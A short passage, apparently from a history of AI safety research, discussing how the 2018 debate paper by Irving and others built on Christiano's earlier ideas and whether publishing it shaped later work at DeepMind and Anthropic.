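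Debate is the best evidence that the papers themselves mattered. Christiano wrote in the 2018 thread that his main argument for debates went back to 2015, so this basic idea was also older than its paper. But the paper added the rules of a game and a theorem about what perfect players could achieve. DeepMind's theorists later improved on that theorem, and the safety case depends on research of this kind to connect skill at debate with honesty. The earlier discussion of debate apparently didn't include the proof, though an informal post could have. Anthropic's researchers also started from the published proposal, though their update refers to OpenAI's blog post as well as the paper.

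Irving was involved in most of this work and could have continued it without publishing anything in 2018, so the laboratories would probably have produced the book summaries, the critiques and some version of the debate experiments anyway. Publication mattered most to people who could not ask the authors directly, such as the students in New York and the complexity theorists in Texas.
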